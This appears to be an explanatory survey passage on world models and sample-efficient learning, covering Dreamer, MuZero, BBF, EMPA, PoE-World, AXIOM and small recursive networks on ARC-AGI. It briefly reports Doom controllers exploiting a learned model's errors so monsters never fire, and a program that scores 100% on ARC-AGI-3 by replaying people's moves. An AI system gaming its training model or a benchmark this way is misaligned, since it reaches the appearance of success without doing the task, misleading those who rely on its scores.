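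Byrd and colleagues tried to make planning less sensitive to irrelevant parts of an image. Their model, CF-JEPA, divides LeWorldModel's 192 numbers into two groups. Training encourages 128 of them to reveal which action the agent took between two frames, and penalises the other 64 for revealing it. The planner then uses only the 128. The researchers added two coloured rectangles at the edges of the image as distractors and compared CF-JEPA with LeWorldModel and with SMWM, a simpler model whose whole embedding has to reveal the action. The table shows success rates without and with the rectangles:

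| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
| Push-T | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| Cube | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |
| Two-Room | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |

LeWorldModel's embeddings collapsed with the rectangles present. CF-JEPA still performed well, but on three of the four tasks SMWM did about equally well without dividing the embedding. Dividing it helped more on Reacher and when there were more rectangles. With more rectangles on Push-T, CF-JEPA kept a success rate of 57%, while SMWM's fell to 27%. In clean scenes, CF-JEPA did much worse than LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher.

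Byrd and colleagues assume that whatever the agent can't influence is irrelevant to its task. This assumption holds for rectangles at the edge of the screen, but a car's planner must account for a pedestrian stepping into the road even though the car can't control the pedestrian.

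## Can an agent learn mainly from imagined experience?

The planners described so far run their world model every time they choose an action, which is why V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per move. An agent can instead train a policy beforehand, mostly on imagined experience generated by the world model. The policy then picks each action in a single pass through a network. Some agents now take well over a thousand imagined steps for every real one, but they all need real experience, their own or somebody else's, to train the world model.

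### Dyna's loop

After each real move, an agent in Sutton's Dyna architecture updates that move's value and records in its model where the move led and what reward followed. It then picks some moves it has made before, looks up their results in the model, and updates their values as if it had just made them again.

In the earlier maze, where an experimenter moves the food from the left box to the right, the model-free learner needed nine trials on average to change its route, while a Dyna agent needs three. On the first trial it finds the left box empty, and imagined moves update the values back to the junction before the next trial. It then chooses at random until it enters the right corridor, which takes two trials on average. When it finds the food, it has to update only two more values, first for the middle of the corridor and then for the junction. This takes 12 imagined moves on average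 if the agent picks at random among its six stored moves.

### Practising inside a model of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent learned to steer on the real track. It scored 632 without access to the predictor's memory and 906 with it, and a score of 900 counts as solving the task.

In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a world model. The game was a scene from Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play, about 17 hours if those runs were of typical length, and trained a model to predict the next embedding and whether the player would die. The score is the number of steps survived, so these predictions were enough to replace the game. To find a controller, they tried many candidates inside the model, kept the best and tried new ones similar to them.

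Some of the early controllers exploited errors in the model, moving so that its monsters never fired or so that fireballs vanished while they were forming. A controller could read the predictor's internal memory, which made such errors easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this behaviour as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. The same problem occurs in planning, where it is called model exploitation.

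Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next state, and they trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

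At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, so the controller survived almost to the limit of 2,100 steps. In the real game, that controller did slightly worse than random play, which lasts 210 steps, while the one trained at a temperature of 1.15 easily passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task. The scores inside the model did not predict these results, and Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game.

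### How Dreamer learns

Collecting all the data in advance with random actions works only if random play reaches every important situation. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents keep collecting data as they improve, as Dyna does. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which learned over 150 tasks with the same settings. It repeats these steps:

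1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each image, action and reward.
2. An encoder turns each stored image xₜ into an embedding zₜ, with the help of a memory hₜ of what came before.
3. The world model updates its memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and uses it to predict the next embedding. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training reduces the errors in all of these predictions.
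4. From many stored moments, the model rolls out 15 imagined steps. A policy network, the actor, chooses the actions.
5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow each state. The actor learns to prefer actions that lead to more reward than the critic expected.

As in LeCun's design, the critic accounts for what happens after the rollout ends. Suppose a rollout contains one reward of 1, on its tenth step, and the critic gives the final state a value of 5. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the estimated return is

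0.997⁹ × 1 + 0.997¹⁵ × 5 ≈ 0.97 + 4.78 = 5.75

If the critic's value for the starting state was 5, the rollout went 0.75 better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to choose those actions. Dreamer actually uses a weighted average of several such sums, each computed with the rollout cut off at a different length.

Rollouts consist of embeddings, which the agent doesn't need to turn into images. During training, though, a decoder has to reconstruct each real image from the model's state. When Hafner and colleagues stopped this reconstruction from shaping the embeddings, performance fell more than when they stopped the reward and value predictions from doing so, evidently because rewards alone gave the model too little to learn from.

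### MuZero predicts only what a search needs

MuZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses an implicit model that predicts only quantities relevant to planning, according to Zidan and colleagues. Given a hidden state and an action, the model predicts the next hidden state and a reward. It also predicts a value and a policy for each hidden state. MuZero has no decoder, so the hidden state need not resemble the screen or the board.

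MuZero uses these predictions in a tree search. It starts with moves that the policy favours, uses the model to look a few steps ahead, and then runs more simulations through the branches with higher values. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%, but the states that follow A have low predicted values. The search might then send 15 of its 50 simulations through A and 35 through B. MuZero will usually play B, and it trains its policy towards 30% for A and 70% for B, so the next search starts with better move probabilities.

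This design wastes no capacity on irrelevant visual detail. But rewards and search results provide little training signal when an agent has played for only two hours. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant, therefore also trains its predicted hidden state to match the encoder's embedding of the actual next frame, much as a JEPA does.

### Two hours of Atari

Researchers compare these agents on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent may take 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours of play at 60 frames a second. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that on Atari 100k the agent trains on 128 stored steps for every new one. If each stored step starts a 15-step rollout, the agent trains on about 1,900 imagined steps per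 real step, compared with 100 in Sutton's maze.

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

score = (agent − random play) / (person − random play)

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference score is 30.5, a gap of 28.8. An agent that earns 16.1 points is 14.4 above random play, so it scores 14.4 / 28.8 = 50%. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the people who set the reference scores had practised under the same limits as the agents, so a score of 100% doesn't mean expert play.

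EfficientZero reported a mean of about 190% across the games and a median above 100%. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named its successor, EfficientZero V2, as the record holder. Hafner and colleagues caution that the original EfficientZero also restarted levels early to get more varied data, which makes its scores hard to compare with others. The agents in the next table train on imagined experience and act without a search:

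| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2020 | 33% | 13% |
| IRIS | 2022 | 105% | 29% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% |
| STORM | 2023 | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
| EMERALD | 2025 | 134% | 51% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

Every agent except SimPLe has a mean score above human level, but all have medians well below it. A few easy games cause most of the gap between mean and median. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a DreamerV3 score of 82 in Boxing, where a person gets about 12 and random play about 0. That is roughly 680% of human level, which alone adds 26 percentage points to the mean. The median better reflects performance on a typical game, and it has improved modestly since DreamerV3.

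Some of it may also be noise. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reran STORM with its official code and got a mean of 114% instead of 127%. That 13-point gap is larger than several of the differences in the table. The same paper reports 110% for a single model that plays all 26 games, whereas researchers usually train a separate model for each game.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets no points until it reaches the other side, which random play almost never achieves. DreamerV3 and STORM both scored 0. A model trained only on play that earned no reward will predict none, so practising in it can't teach the agent to cross. DIAMOND scored 33, slightly better than a person, but it first had to reach the other side in the real game.

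### Human level without imagined practice

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which Max Schwarzer and others published in 2023, reached about human level on Atari 100k without generating any imagined experience. It is model-free and learns the values of actions from stored real play. It uses a much larger network than earlier agents of this kind and updates the weights many more times per action. Training periodically resets part of the network to keep it from fitting its small dataset too closely.

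Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, reran BBF with two updates per action instead of the eight that work best. Its interquartile mean score, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, was 84% of human level. Averaging the value estimates of five BBF networks raised the score to 96%, but it took about eight times as much computation as using one network and did better in only 15 of the 26 games. Making a single network about five times larger lowered the score to 72% and took 14 times as much computation.

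An agent can evidently learn a lot from two hours of play by training on the same recordings repeatedly. A world model also lets the agent try actions it didn't take, but in these games that hasn't given a decisive advantage.

But BBF's network still learns, as a side task, to predict the embeddings of future states, a method taken from an earlier agent called SPR. *NASDAQ* reports a median of 42% for SPR, not far below DreamerV3's 49%, although SPR's mean was only 65%. BBF is therefore good evidence that agents don't need rollouts on this benchmark, but much weaker evidence that they don't need to learn how the world changes.

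### Trading computation for interaction

More computation can also make DreamerV3 more sample-efficient. Hafner and colleagues tested versions with 12 million to 400 million parameters in two environments, and the larger ones scored higher and needed less interaction. Training more often on each stored step had a similar effect.

Learning from imagined experience takes little computation on small tasks. DreamerV3 needs about 2.4 hours on one graphics processor for the two hours of play in an Atari 100k game. Long tasks require much more computation. PPO, a standard model-free method that uses each experience far less, ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 with the settings for longer training. The extra computation is worthwhile if each step wears out a robot, but not if the environment is a fast simulator that can easily supply more experience.

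### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The game's world is different in every episode, and a player has to collect 11 other items, such as wood, stone and an iron pickaxe, before finding a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, each of which took nine days on one graphics processor.

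The exploration was impressive, but the agent learned slowly. At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is 58 days of continuous play. Even then, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier by speeding up block breaking and letting the agent craft an item with a single command. The agent received a reward for each of the 12 items, so it could start learning before it had discovered the whole chain.

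Dreamer 4 had to learn without playing. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. They trained the agent in three phases. First, a world model learned to predict the video from the actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, which came from a log of events in the recordings. Finally, they trained the policy inside the world model, whose weights were frozen.

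The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, imitated the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got beyond making sticks when it could learn only from recordings. Imagined practice helped most with the later items, where imitation alone did worst.

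Dreamer 4 took no real actions while learning, but it trained on 106 days of human play, nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 played itself. Training its two-billion-parameter model took 256 to 1,024 Google TPU chips. During the test, a fixed list of instructions guided the agent from one item to the next, so it didn't have to find its own subgoals.

The more promising result for sample efficiency is that the world model can learn from video with few recorded actions. Video is plentiful, but most of it has no record of which buttons the player pressed. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video while hiding most of the actions. With only 100 hours of recorded actions, the model gained at least 85% of the accuracy that it gained from all 2,541 hours. It also learned to follow commands fairly well in two regions of the game where it had seen no actions. However, these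 tests measured the accuracy of predicted video, and the agent that found diamonds had the full set of actions.

### Worlds made of video

A model that can produce convincing video and respond to commands might be used to train agents on tasks that have no simulator. The original Genie, from Google DeepMind, was an early attempt. According to Wang and colleagues, it learned from internet videos with no record of the players' actions. It inferred a set of "latent actions" that accounted for the changes between frames, and a person could use these to move around in a generated two-dimensional game.

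Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore in real time. DeepMind said the scenes stay consistent for a few minutes and the model can remember what it has shown for about one minute. Wang and colleagues note that DeepMind released Genie 2 and 3 without a formal paper, so these durations are DeepMind's own claims. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap add that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which rules out most of what a player does in Minecraft. They also report that such models often need many processors to run one scene and still get the details of object interactions wrong.

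For Minecraft, they measured how well such models hold up. A person tried to complete 16 tasks inside each one, such as building a wall or riding a boat. "Memory" is the length of recent video that a model can take into account:

| Model | Memory | Frames per second on one processor | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 0.8 s | 2 | too slow to test |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 |
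| Oasis (large) | 1.6 s | about 5 (estimated) | 5 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 |

After a player placed a few blocks, the large version of Oasis tended to fill in the rest of a building. An agent practising there would learn that it only needs to place the first few blocks. Dreamer 4 avoided this error, but if a player looked away from a chest for more than ten seconds, something else might replace it. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed.

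An agent learning from imagined experience also needs rewards. Dreamer 4 learned to predict them from the event log, but ordinary internet video has no such log, so learning from it would require another way to judge success.

### Good agents with poor models

High scores might suggest that the agents' world models are accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this by training five agents, freezing their finished world models, and then training a new policy from scratch inside each one. The new policies learned by the same method as the originals but got no feedback from the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21:

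| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance. When they repeated the test on all 26 games with four of the models, the new policies did worse in at least 22 games for each model, and in all 26 for STORM.

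The models made obvious errors, such as balls that disappeared, changed direction in mid-air or bounced off nothing. The ball covers only a few pixels, so it adds little to a model's training error. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained the models on fixed recordings with an extra penalty for errors on the ball. With this penalty, policies that learned from the generated images scored 6 to 12 points higher for every model except STORM's. The best average score was still only −1, and a person had to specify that the ball mattered.

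The originals may succeed because a Dyna-style agent keeps returning to the real game, which lets it correct its model. The model then only has to be accurate for a few steps at a time, in situations close to those the agent's current behaviour leads to. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policy continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected and Simulus did not get worse, so the explanation is at best partly right.

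Dreamer 4 also practised in a frozen model, and it improved. It had over a thousand times more recorded play per game than the Atari agents. Its policy began as an imitation of human players, and a penalty during practice kept it close to their play. Lu and colleagues' new policies did not start from imitation and could drift into situations that the model predicted wrongly.

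## Do programs, objects and small recursive networks learn from fewer examples?

The Pong models in the previous section lost track of the ball partly because nothing in their design required a ball to keep existing. They had to learn from pixels that the screen contains objects and that objects move smoothly. A designer can instead build such knowledge into the learner, which leaves it fewer hypotheses, or candidate rules, to choose from. The learner then needs fewer examples to find the right hypothesis, provided the built-in knowledge has not ruled it out.

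### Three observations and six rules

Suppose a game has eight kinds of object, each red or blue, square or round, and large or small. Some kinds kill the player on contact. If any combination of kinds could be deadly, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner that assumes a single feature makes an object deadly has only six rules to consider, such as "red kills" or "squares kill".

| Object touched | Result | Rules left from 256 | Rules left from six |
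|---|---|---|---|
| large red square | player dies | 128 | red, square, large |
| small red circle | player survives | 64 | square, large |
| small blue square | player dies | 32 | square |

The learner with six rules can now predict the outcome for all eight kinds. The other learner can predict it only for the three kinds it has touched, because for each of the other five, half of its 32 remaining rules predict death and half predict survival.

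But if squares and large objects both killed, the three results would have been the same. The learner with six rules would predict from all of them that a large blue circle was safe, walk into it and die. None of its rules would then fit what it had seen, whereas the slower learner would still have the true rule on its list.

A standard calculation gives the number of examples a learner saves by considering fewer rules. A rule that is wrong at least a tenth of the time has at most a 0.9ᵐ chance of fitting m random examples. With N rules, the chance that at least one such rule fits them all is at most N × 0.9ᵐ. Keeping this below 5% takes 94 examples for a thousand rules and 160 for a million. Because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of N, an assumption that halves the list of rules saves very few examples, and one that saves many has to eliminate almost all the rules.

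### Letters as pen strokes

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applied this idea to handwriting. Its method, Bayesian program learning, assumes that somebody drew each character with a pen. It represents a character as a small program that specifies the strokes, the simpler movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones.

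Given one image, the method searches for programs that could have produced it and scores each one:

score = P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

The first factor gives common kinds of stroke a higher probability, the second allows for variation in the hand's movements, and the third describes how ink reaches the page. A plus sign, for example, is more likely to be two long strokes that cross than four short ones that meet. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, the method refits the program to that image and checks how well the refitted program explains it.

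The method first learned from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, including recordings of the pen's movements. It then had to match a single image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet to the same character among 20. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The method's error rate was 3.3% and people's was 4.5%, though the people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A version of the method that could use only one stroke per character had an error rate of 14.0%.

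In a progress report three years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compared these results with those of newer neural networks. The table shows error rates on the same kind of test after different amounts of background training:

| Learner | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 4.2% | 3.3% | – |
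| Simple convolutional network | 23.2% | 13.5% | – |
| Prototypical network | 30.1% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

This comparison shows unusually clearly how more data can make up for fewer built-in assumptions. With five alphabets, the built-in theory of writing helps a great deal. With 30 alphabets and extra characters made by rotating the real ones, a network with no such theory made fewer errors than the program learner had, although it also trained on randomly distorted images.

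The program learner had one advantage in this comparison, because it had the pen recordings and the networks had only images. It needs just one example of a new character, but it also needs the background alphabets. It also assumes that each image was drawn with a pen, which isn't true of photographs, so the method would need a different theory for them.

### Inferring the rules of a game

EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) makes similar assumptions about video games. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave it a small language for describing games. A description lists the kinds of object and how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. In these descriptions, objects affect each other only when they touch, and all objects of one kind behave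 alike.

The agent keeps the descriptions that best explain what it has seen. It uses the most probable one as a world model and searches through imagined moves for a way to win. It also plans experiments. If it has never seen the player touch a blue block, it makes reaching one a goal in itself, even if this takes a long series of moves. Because objects of the same kind behave alike, one contact is often enough to learn the rule for that kind.

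The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games and collected data from 300 people, 20 for each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so people couldn't recognise a key or a ladder. This removed much of the advantage that Dubey and colleagues measured. Efficiency was defined as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per action. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 games, and EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. DDQN, a model-free agent, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

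EMPA failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, so it needed both a compact set of hypotheses and a way to choose informative observations. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, which random moves rarely achieve. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the rest.

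The language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games with ten kinds of object. By the earlier calculation, about 850 random examples would be enough to choose among them, so learning a game within a few hundred well-chosen actions is less surprising.

The main weakness is that EMPA's assumptions were true by design, because all 90 games were written in the same description language that EMPA used for its hypotheses. It also received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that don't match its hypotheses so closely. The experiment therefore shows how much the right assumptions help, but it doesn't show how a machine could find them.

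### Letting a language model write the rules

A language model can write rules in an ordinary programming language, so they aren't limited to what a special-purpose language can express. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build world models for two Atari games. An earlier system, WorldCoder, used a language model to write one large program that explained everything, which was hard to get right beyond simple grid games. PoE-World instead combines hundreds of short Python programs, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies".

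The system turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions together:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

The weights θ measure how far to trust each program. Suppose a ball is falling and reaches the floor. One program gives an 80% probability to the ball falling further and 10% each to it stopping and rising. Another predicts a bounce, with 80% for rising and 10% for each of the others. If their weights are 1 and 2, raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for rising, 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for falling and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for stopping. When these are scaled to add up to 1, rising has a probability of 88%. A program that doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability and so has no effect. The system fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes programs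 whose weights are too low.

The researchers gave PoE-World less than a minute of demonstration for each game and then let it take at most 3,000 steps of its own. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first reward requires a long climb to a key. PoE-World's agent collected the key even though the demonstration never reached it, while the model-free method PPO earned no reward in 20 million steps. The agent also got the key in a rearranged level with extra enemies and ladders, for which it had no demonstration.

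PoE-World's Pong result is less impressive so far. Its agent scored −12.3, losing by roughly 21 points to 9. PPO needed over a million steps to beat that score. DIAMOND's agent needed far more interaction than PoE-World's, but it scored 19.7 after 100,000 actions in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

PoE-World also needs a list of objects from a detector, which the researchers had to repair by hand for each game, so they tested only two. The small amount of interaction it needs doesn't include the pretraining of the language model that supplies its assumptions. That pretraining used a huge amount of text, probably including a lot of game code and perhaps descriptions of these two games. This knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since a language model choosing the moves directly scored −20 in Pong and never reached the key.

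### Objects instead of pixels

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that finds the objects itself. It assumes that an image consists of objects, that each object moves in one of a few simple ways, and that objects affect one another only occasionally. Four parts, each a mixture model (a way of sorting data into groups while learning what each group looks like), put this into practice:

- One part assigns every pixel to an object according to its colour and position, and adds an object if the existing ones can't explain the pixel.
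- Another groups objects of similar colour and shape into types, so that what the agent learns about one applies to the rest.
- The third keeps a shared library of motions, such as falling or sliding. Each is a linear formula, next = D × current + b.
- The last part selects a motion for each object from its type, the agent's action and the nearest object. It also predicts the reward.

Suppose a ball's height goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3. The formula "next = current − 1" explains the first four changes but not the fifth. AXIOM can immediately add "next = current + 1" to its library and link it to the paddle that was beside the ball. A neural network would adjust thousands of weights slightly and need to see many more bounces. AXIOM learns from each frame once, doesn't store past gameplay, and later merges redundant groups.

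*AXIOM* tests its agent on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games in which an agent has 10,000 steps, a tenth of the Atari 100k limit. It reports that the agent learned faster and performed better than DreamerV3 and BBF within this limit, with far fewer parameters.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The paper's contact authors work for Verses, an AI company that publishes AXIOM's code and has an interest in its success. They also designed the benchmark, whose games contain single-coloured shapes that follow smooth paths and rarely interact. AXIOM assumes almost exactly this, so the test has the same weakness as EMPA's. A photograph of a kitchen would be much harder to divide into objects this way, because a single cup has many colours and may be half hidden behind a kettle.

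The standard version of AXIOM learns how close two objects must be to affect each other. In the paper's tests, AXIOM scored higher in most games when the researchers set this distance by hand, but they then had to find a suitable value for each game.

### Repeating a small computation

Small recursive networks also build in an assumption, which is that repeating the same step leads to the answer. They apply the same small set of weights over and over, so they can represent fewer functions than a deep network with separate weights in every layer. This restriction suits problems like Sudoku, where each digit a player fills in helps them work out others.

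In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present a small recursive network with 27 million parameters. Most of the team works at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. The model's fast module updates its state several times, then its slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. The team compares this design with planning in the brain. The model produces a complete answer after each round and can use up to 16 rounds to improve it. Training adjusts the weights after every round, so the model learns to improve a poor answer as well as to start a good one.

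Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with two layers. It keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y and a kind of scratchpad z. Each cycle has two parts:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model runs three cycles in each round and uses the same network seven times per cycle, so a full run of 16 rounds uses the network 336 times. Both models learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles and maze solving from 1,000 mazes. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples.

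| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, fixed links between cells | 5 to 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

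The ARC-AGI scores were higher than those of most language models in the comparison, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at the time, and language models have improved a great deal since. The three language models that Wang and colleagues tested on the Sudokus and mazes solved none. These puzzles aren't hard for computers, though, and an ordinary solver programmed with the rules of Sudoku needs no training examples.

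The last row shows that a useful assumption can be specific to one kind of problem. A network with fixed links between positions learns Sudoku quickly, since each cell always constrains the same other cells. In a maze, the relevant cells depend on where the walls are, and the same design solved none of the mazes.

The claim of learning from 1,000 examples also needs qualifying. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues mention "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudoku alongside 1,000 training samples, but the near-perfect result came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000, the score was 55%. For the Tiny Recursive Model, Jolicoeur-Martineau also made 1,000 reshuffled copies of every training puzzle, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s. The copies are valid because the rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike, but a person supplied that fact, so the network didn't have to discover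 it.

### How much the hierarchy matters

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in August 2025. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, confirmed that the model works, with scores of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered.

Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. Allowing one round of improvement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 improvement rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without any, even when both had only one round at test time.

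Jolicoeur-Martineau's results on Sudoku support the view that the hierarchy is unnecessary. Using two separate networks lowered the Tiny Recursive Model's score from 87.4% to 82.4%, and doubling the number of layers while halving the repetitions lowered it to 79.5%. The largest effect came from calculating corrections by tracing errors back through a whole cycle of seven steps, which raised the score from 56.5% to 87.4%. The older model traces errors through only the last two steps, which is mathematically justified if its states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they hadn't. She suspects that repetition helps because a small network is less able to memorise its training puzzles, but has no theory to confirm it.

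### Training on the test's own examples

The more serious objection is that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained on the worked examples from the ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles, in up to 1,000 altered versions with different colours, rotations and positions. This isn't cheating, because the model never saw the answers it had to produce, but it means the scores don't show that the model learned to reason from about 1,000 puzzles and then applied this skill to new ones. When ARC Prize trained it on the evaluation puzzles alone, without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set, so most of its ability came from practising on the puzzles in the test.

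When it answers, the model receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the worked examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. A person can look at three examples of a new puzzle and try it immediately, but this model has to be trained again first. For ARC Prize's 100 hidden tasks, training and answering together took over nine hours and cost about $150.

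The model is data-efficient, since it uses a few examples per puzzle and no pretraining, but it hasn't acquired a general skill it can use on the next puzzle. ARC Prize compares the training to writing a separate program for each task into the network's weights. CompressARC, which trains a network on one puzzle with no outside data, gets about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. SOAR, which fine-tunes a language model on its own attempts to write explicit programs, reaches up to 52%, but it starts from a pretrained model.

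Altered copies of a puzzle also help when the model answers. Both recursive models solve many altered versions of each ARC-AGI puzzle, undo the alterations in their answers and choose the final answer by vote. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) identified this voting as one source of the released Tiny Recursive Model's performance. ARC Prize had found that in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model the copies mattered more in training than in the vote, and that 300 copies per puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000.

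*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) builds the interchangeability of symbols into the structure of a small recursive network. Swapping the 3s and 7s in a puzzle therefore swaps them in the answer, and the network doesn't have to learn this from reshuffled copies. The model has only 2 million parameters. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) develops a probabilistic version of a model that could give only one fixed answer to each question, which is a limitation when several answers are correct.

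Nobody yet has a full account of how the repeated steps solve a puzzle. Wang and colleagues thought, from the intermediate answers, that their model explored several routes through a maze at once and backtracked in Sudoku, but they couldn't establish which algorithm it used. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) investigates this by altering the model's internal states as it works on Sudoku and mazes. The study only reads the states for ARC-AGI, because those puzzles vary so much that the effects of altering the states would be hard to interpret.

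## How are fast learning and physical understanding tested?

A program can get a perfect score on a benchmark without being able to learn. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one that scores 100% on the 25 public games of the organization's newest benchmark by replaying moves that people made, which would not help it on a new game.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a definition of intelligence that excludes such programs. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it already knows. Suppose two programs both win 90% of their matches at a new board game, one after 20 practice matches and the other after 20 million. The first seems to be a far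 more efficient learner, but if its designer had written the winning strategy into it, the 20 matches would be no evidence of learning.

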